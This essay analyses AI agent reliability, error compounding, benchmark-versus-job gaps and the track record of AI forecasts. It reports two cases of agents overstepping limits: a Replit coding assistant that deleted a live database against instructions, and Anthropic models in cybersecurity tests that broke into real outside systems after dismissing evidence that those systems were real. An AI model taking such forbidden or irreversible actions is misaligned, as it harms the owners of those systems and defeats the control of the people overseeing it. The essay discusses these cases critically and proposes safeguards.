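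A more basic objection is that enough capability would make the gap disappear. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, whatever its developers were aiming for. The formula for consistency of results supports this. If an agent's chance of completing a task is $p$, its score on that task is

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

The consistency score is 0 when an agent succeeds at a task half the time, 0.16 at 70%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. A 20-point gain in accuracy from 50% to 70% raises consistency by only 0.16, while a nine-point gain from 90% to 99% raises it by 0.32. So consistency could stay low for years and then rise quickly as success rates near 100%.

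The objection therefore holds for consistency, but only if success rates do get that close to 100%. It is weaker for safety, because the few remaining failures could still be very harmful. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They suggest demanding more reliability from agents that work unsupervised, since someone who reviews an agent's work can catch many of its mistakes. So an agent that completes 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone.

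### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are difficult partly because errors add up. If an agent makes a mistake on a fraction $e$ of its steps, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing $n$ steps is

$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

| Mistakes | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

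An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will probably fail a task of 100 steps. But cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it do tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success. Steady reductions in a small error rate can therefore produce very rapid growth in time horizons.

This formula makes agents look more dependable than METR's curves do. With a constant error rate, an agent's 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon, but METR's figures for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of ten, or five when the common slope is used. This is probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, as GPT-5's results show. Shortening tasks reduces the number of steps, but some short tasks still contain a step the agent cannot do.

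Checking each step makes an agent much more likely to finish a long task correctly. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on one step in 100, but a check catches 90% of the mistakes and the agent redoes those steps until they pass. About one mistake in 1,000 steps gets through, so the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. Programming suits this method well, because an agent can run its code and see whether it works.

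The check has to catch mistakes that the agent would otherwise repeat. If half the mistakes come from a false belief that the checker shares, the check misses all of them, and the chance of finishing 100 steps is only about 57%. An agent that has misread which currency a customer paid in may check its refund calculation several times and find nothing wrong. Retrying also doesn't help after an irreversible action, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

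### Agents at work inside the companies

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, while an employee usually relies on knowledge of a project and the people involved. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of a program checking part of it. METR also based its human times on people who were new to each project, so an experienced employee might need much less than 12 hours for a "12-hour" task.

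OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rates on its own researchers' work generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those successes reflect what an agent and a researcher can do together, much as Waymo's crash figures reflect the help its cars get from remote staff. OpenAI used another agent to judge success and left out sessions where the outcome was unclear, so the rates are approximate.

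*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. A researcher can therefore delegate the checks to agents and do the difficult coding without them.

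Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts based on time horizons, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that these internal records show benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September, he puts the benchmark-based estimate at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. That implies OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

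The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on other benchmarks into a time horizon, and it is well beyond the range that METR considered reliable in May. Naam also lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. If 15% of researchers' requests are impossible or too vague, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even if the true gap is only fivefold, it would be a mistake to treat a benchmark's 80% horizon as the length of job an employer can safely hand over.

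METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses fit developers' reliance on training tasks with checkable answers. Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Rabanser on the reliability study, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

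### When the simulation was real

Sometimes an agent carries out every step competently but misunderstands its situation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation. They came across signs that the systems were real, but discounted them and carried on with the task.

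This is a clear example of an agent keeping its usual assumption despite contrary evidence. Almost every such test is a simulation, so the assumption had probably been right nearly every time. Suppose 999 tests in 1,000 are simulated, and an agent sees something 50 times as common in real systems as in simulated ones. The chance that the system is real rises from 0.1% to about 5%. A simulation would still be more likely, but a 5% chance of breaking into a real company's computers is a good reason to stop and ask.

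The models' mistake may therefore have been in how they acted as much as in what they believed. Training alone is also hard to blame, since the people running the tests had given the models false information, and a human tester told the same thing might have carried on too. Repeating the task or having a second copy of the model check it might not have helped, because both would have started from the same false statement. Cutting the test computers off from the internet would have worked whatever the models believed.

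## How forecasts made from each view have fared

Both sides can explain almost any result after the fact, so dated predictions are a fairer test. The best-known forecast from the scaling side is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

### Dating human-level AI from computing power

Cotra's method forecasts when a human-level model could be trained from the computation its training would need, the computation available so far and how fast that is growing. GPT-3, the largest model at the time, had taken about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. Nobody knows how much computation a human-level model needs, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and gave each a weight. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and varied how far ahead the system would have to plan, from seconds to years. The largest guess, $10^{45}$ operations,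 was an estimate of all the computation in animal brains over evolution.

Developers can afford more each year because they spend more, chips get cheaper, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Multiplying these yearly growth factors gives the growth in "effective compute", $g$. If a human-level model needs $R$ times as much as today's largest, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

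If $R$ is a trillion, the wait is almost 22 years when effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year and under 12 years when it grows 10.7-fold.

Combining all her guesses, Cotra estimated a 15% chance of "transformative AI" by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Scott Alexander reviews the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a comparison by John Crox. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she didn't account for training runs getting longer. She also expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

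Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered the figure because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress on harder problems. But algorithms improved faster on the harder problems, where there was more left to gain. She had written that the rate of algorithmic progress was the input she had spent the least time on. When Crox put the actual growth rates into a 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up research, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

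This is encouraging for the method, but events have tested only its growth rates, not its estimate of how much computing human-level AI would need. Part of Cotra's estimate of how far machine learning lagged behind the brain came from comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, who points out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

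The method also largely assumes the scaling hypothesis. Cotra gave a 10% probability to all her guesses being much too low. Someone who thinks exceptions require a different way of learning would make that probability far higher, and if it were over 50%, the model would give no median date.

### Marcus's predictions

Marcus applied his argument about outliers to the whole field in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He recalled in Fortune (2025) that Elon Musk, LeCun and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had publicly ridiculed him for it. LeCun has since become a critic of scaling himself. Marcus has published yearly lists of predictions since the 2022 article, and *25 AI Predictions for 2025* sorts his forecasts by confidence. The table scores his main predictions as of December 2026.

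| Prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Scaling may already be near diminishing returns (2022) | Wrong about the date; GPT-4 was a large advance a year later |
| Trustworthy AI will need symbolic methods too (2022) | Undecided; agents now run code, but the networks also improved a lot |
| Chatbots will play a part in people's deaths (2022) | Right, by 2023 |
| No leap beyond GPT-4 in 2024, and a price war | Mostly right, though OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 that December |
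| No artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2025 | Right |
| Agents will be unreliable in 2025, except perhaps in narrow uses | Right; programming was the main exception |
| AI will replace few if any radiologists in 2025 | Right |
| Driverless cars will stay in a modest number of cities in 2025, mainly in good weather | Right |
| Developers' profits will be modest or nonexistent in 2025 | Right, though revenue grew quickly |
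| Major AI companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025 | Wrong |
| A July 2025 forecast of AI's progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Undecided |
| People will look back on 2025 as the peak of the bubble | Undecided |

Marcus reviewed his 2022 essay line by line two years later in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and judged it "right on the money". He was generous in places, writing that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. In 2025 he conceded in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that he had not anticipated in the essay how well a tool such as Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work. He has also admitted being "flat out wrong about investors", who gave OpenAI far more money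 than he expected.

Marcus predicted 17 things about 2025 with high confidence, and by his own count 16 came true. That count seems about right, but several of the predictions were easy. He predicted that unreliability and invented facts would "continue to haunt" AI, and hardly anyone expected both to disappear within a year. His prediction about the AI bubble is hard to refute because he added that valuations might go up before they fall.

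Marcus deserves more credit where prominent people had predicted the opposite, as Musk did on AGI and Altman on agents. His clearest miss was in mathematics, where he dismissed a forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and one of the few people to foresee how far AI would get. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months after that forecast. Marcus has been good at predicting how unreliable AI would remain in everyday use, but much worse at predicting the best it could do.

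### Optimists who expected too much too soon

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has since admitted his job predictions were wrong. Radiologists do more than read images, and early systems mostly ignored the patient's written history.

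Optimists were also badly wrong about driverless cars. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla started a small, supervised service in one city in 2025. Sceptics did better on dates. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars in January 2018 and has graded them every year since, which few people on either side have done. But anyone who thought rare situations would stop driverless cars from becoming safer than human drivers was wrong, at least on the city streets where Waymo operates.

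Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Altman expected agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed, along with Hinton's. It had settled five forecasts by August, and the only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The site picks the loudest predictions, so one in five probably understates how well optimists in general have done.

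The forecast about agents failed for mundane reasons. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. Programmers had useful agents by then, but other occupations had nothing comparable.

Some optimistic forecasts have been more accurate. Altman wrote in 2021 that computers able to read legal documents and give medical advice were a few years away, and Marcus replied "Maybe, but maybe not." Models now do both, so Altman was mostly right, though it is still unclear when people can safely rely on the advice.

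The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI reaching superintelligence, far beyond human ability, in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, which is still faster than most people expected. At that rate, something the scenario expected after two years would take 32 months.

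### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some of his own, with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming.

| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
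|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
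| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most, but his forecasts were still too low. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were also too low. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

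He blames his misses on two mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he assumed the pace would fall about halfway back to the old trend. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed amount each period, when they came closer to multiplying by a fixed factor. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every half-year gives 12% two years later, whereas continued doubling gives 64%.

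Most of these six misses have the same cause, which is that progress has been faster since reasoning models appeared, so they are closer to one error than to six independent ones. Both sides can cite this faster progress as support, because reasoning models combined scaling with a new method.

### Why jobs are different from benchmarks

Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor."

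Developers can train models on questions like those in a benchmark, and a model can make up for failing one kind of question by doing well on another. In a job, doing one task well usually doesn't make up for failing at another. For example, an editor who cuts well but sometimes deletes the only copy of an interview would soon lose the job.

A small rise in benchmark scores could accompany a large rise in the share of jobs AI can take over. Suppose each job consists of 30 kinds of task, and an employer can do without the worker only if AI can handle all 30. If AI can handle 90% of all kinds of task, spread at random across jobs, it can take over about 4% of jobs. At 99%, it can take over about 74%, although a benchmark would show a rise of only nine points. Forecasts that AI will replace few workers could therefore hold for years and then quickly prove wrong. In practice, the abilities AI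 lacks, such as judgement, are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so it would take over some jobs early and others much later. Employers also take time to adopt technology that works.

### The range of opinion in late 2026

A year ago, expectations for human-level AI were shifting toward later dates. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* described "imminent AGI" as out of vogue. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more.

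Progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. Models went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He thinks AI research is similar because researchers can measure whether a new method works. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions of its own. Patel replies that models solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need better models more than new theories.

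One measure Patel suggests is loss on text the model has not seen. A large improvement on a rare kind of case barely changes that loss, so an automated researcher could keep lowering it without making the model much better at the exceptions. Patel also suggests measuring how quickly a model masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Those would be better tests of exceptions, though the second would give a researcher very little feedback along the way.

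In late November, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, Digg reported. His standard for minimal AGI is what most people can typically do, so a system could meet it and still miss exceptions that an expert would catch.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he doubts that AI can keep improving itself very far on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. He gives such runaway progress a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

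Kokotajlo accepts that today's models need far more examples than people do to learn something. He expects this weakness to disappear soon after AI takes over AI research. If he is right, today's trouble with exceptions would delay human-level AI only a little. If fixing it takes experience that models can get only by doing real jobs, Erdil's date is more plausible.

Some of these forecasts can soon be checked. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence and Marcus expects no AGI. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry about as fast as a person.
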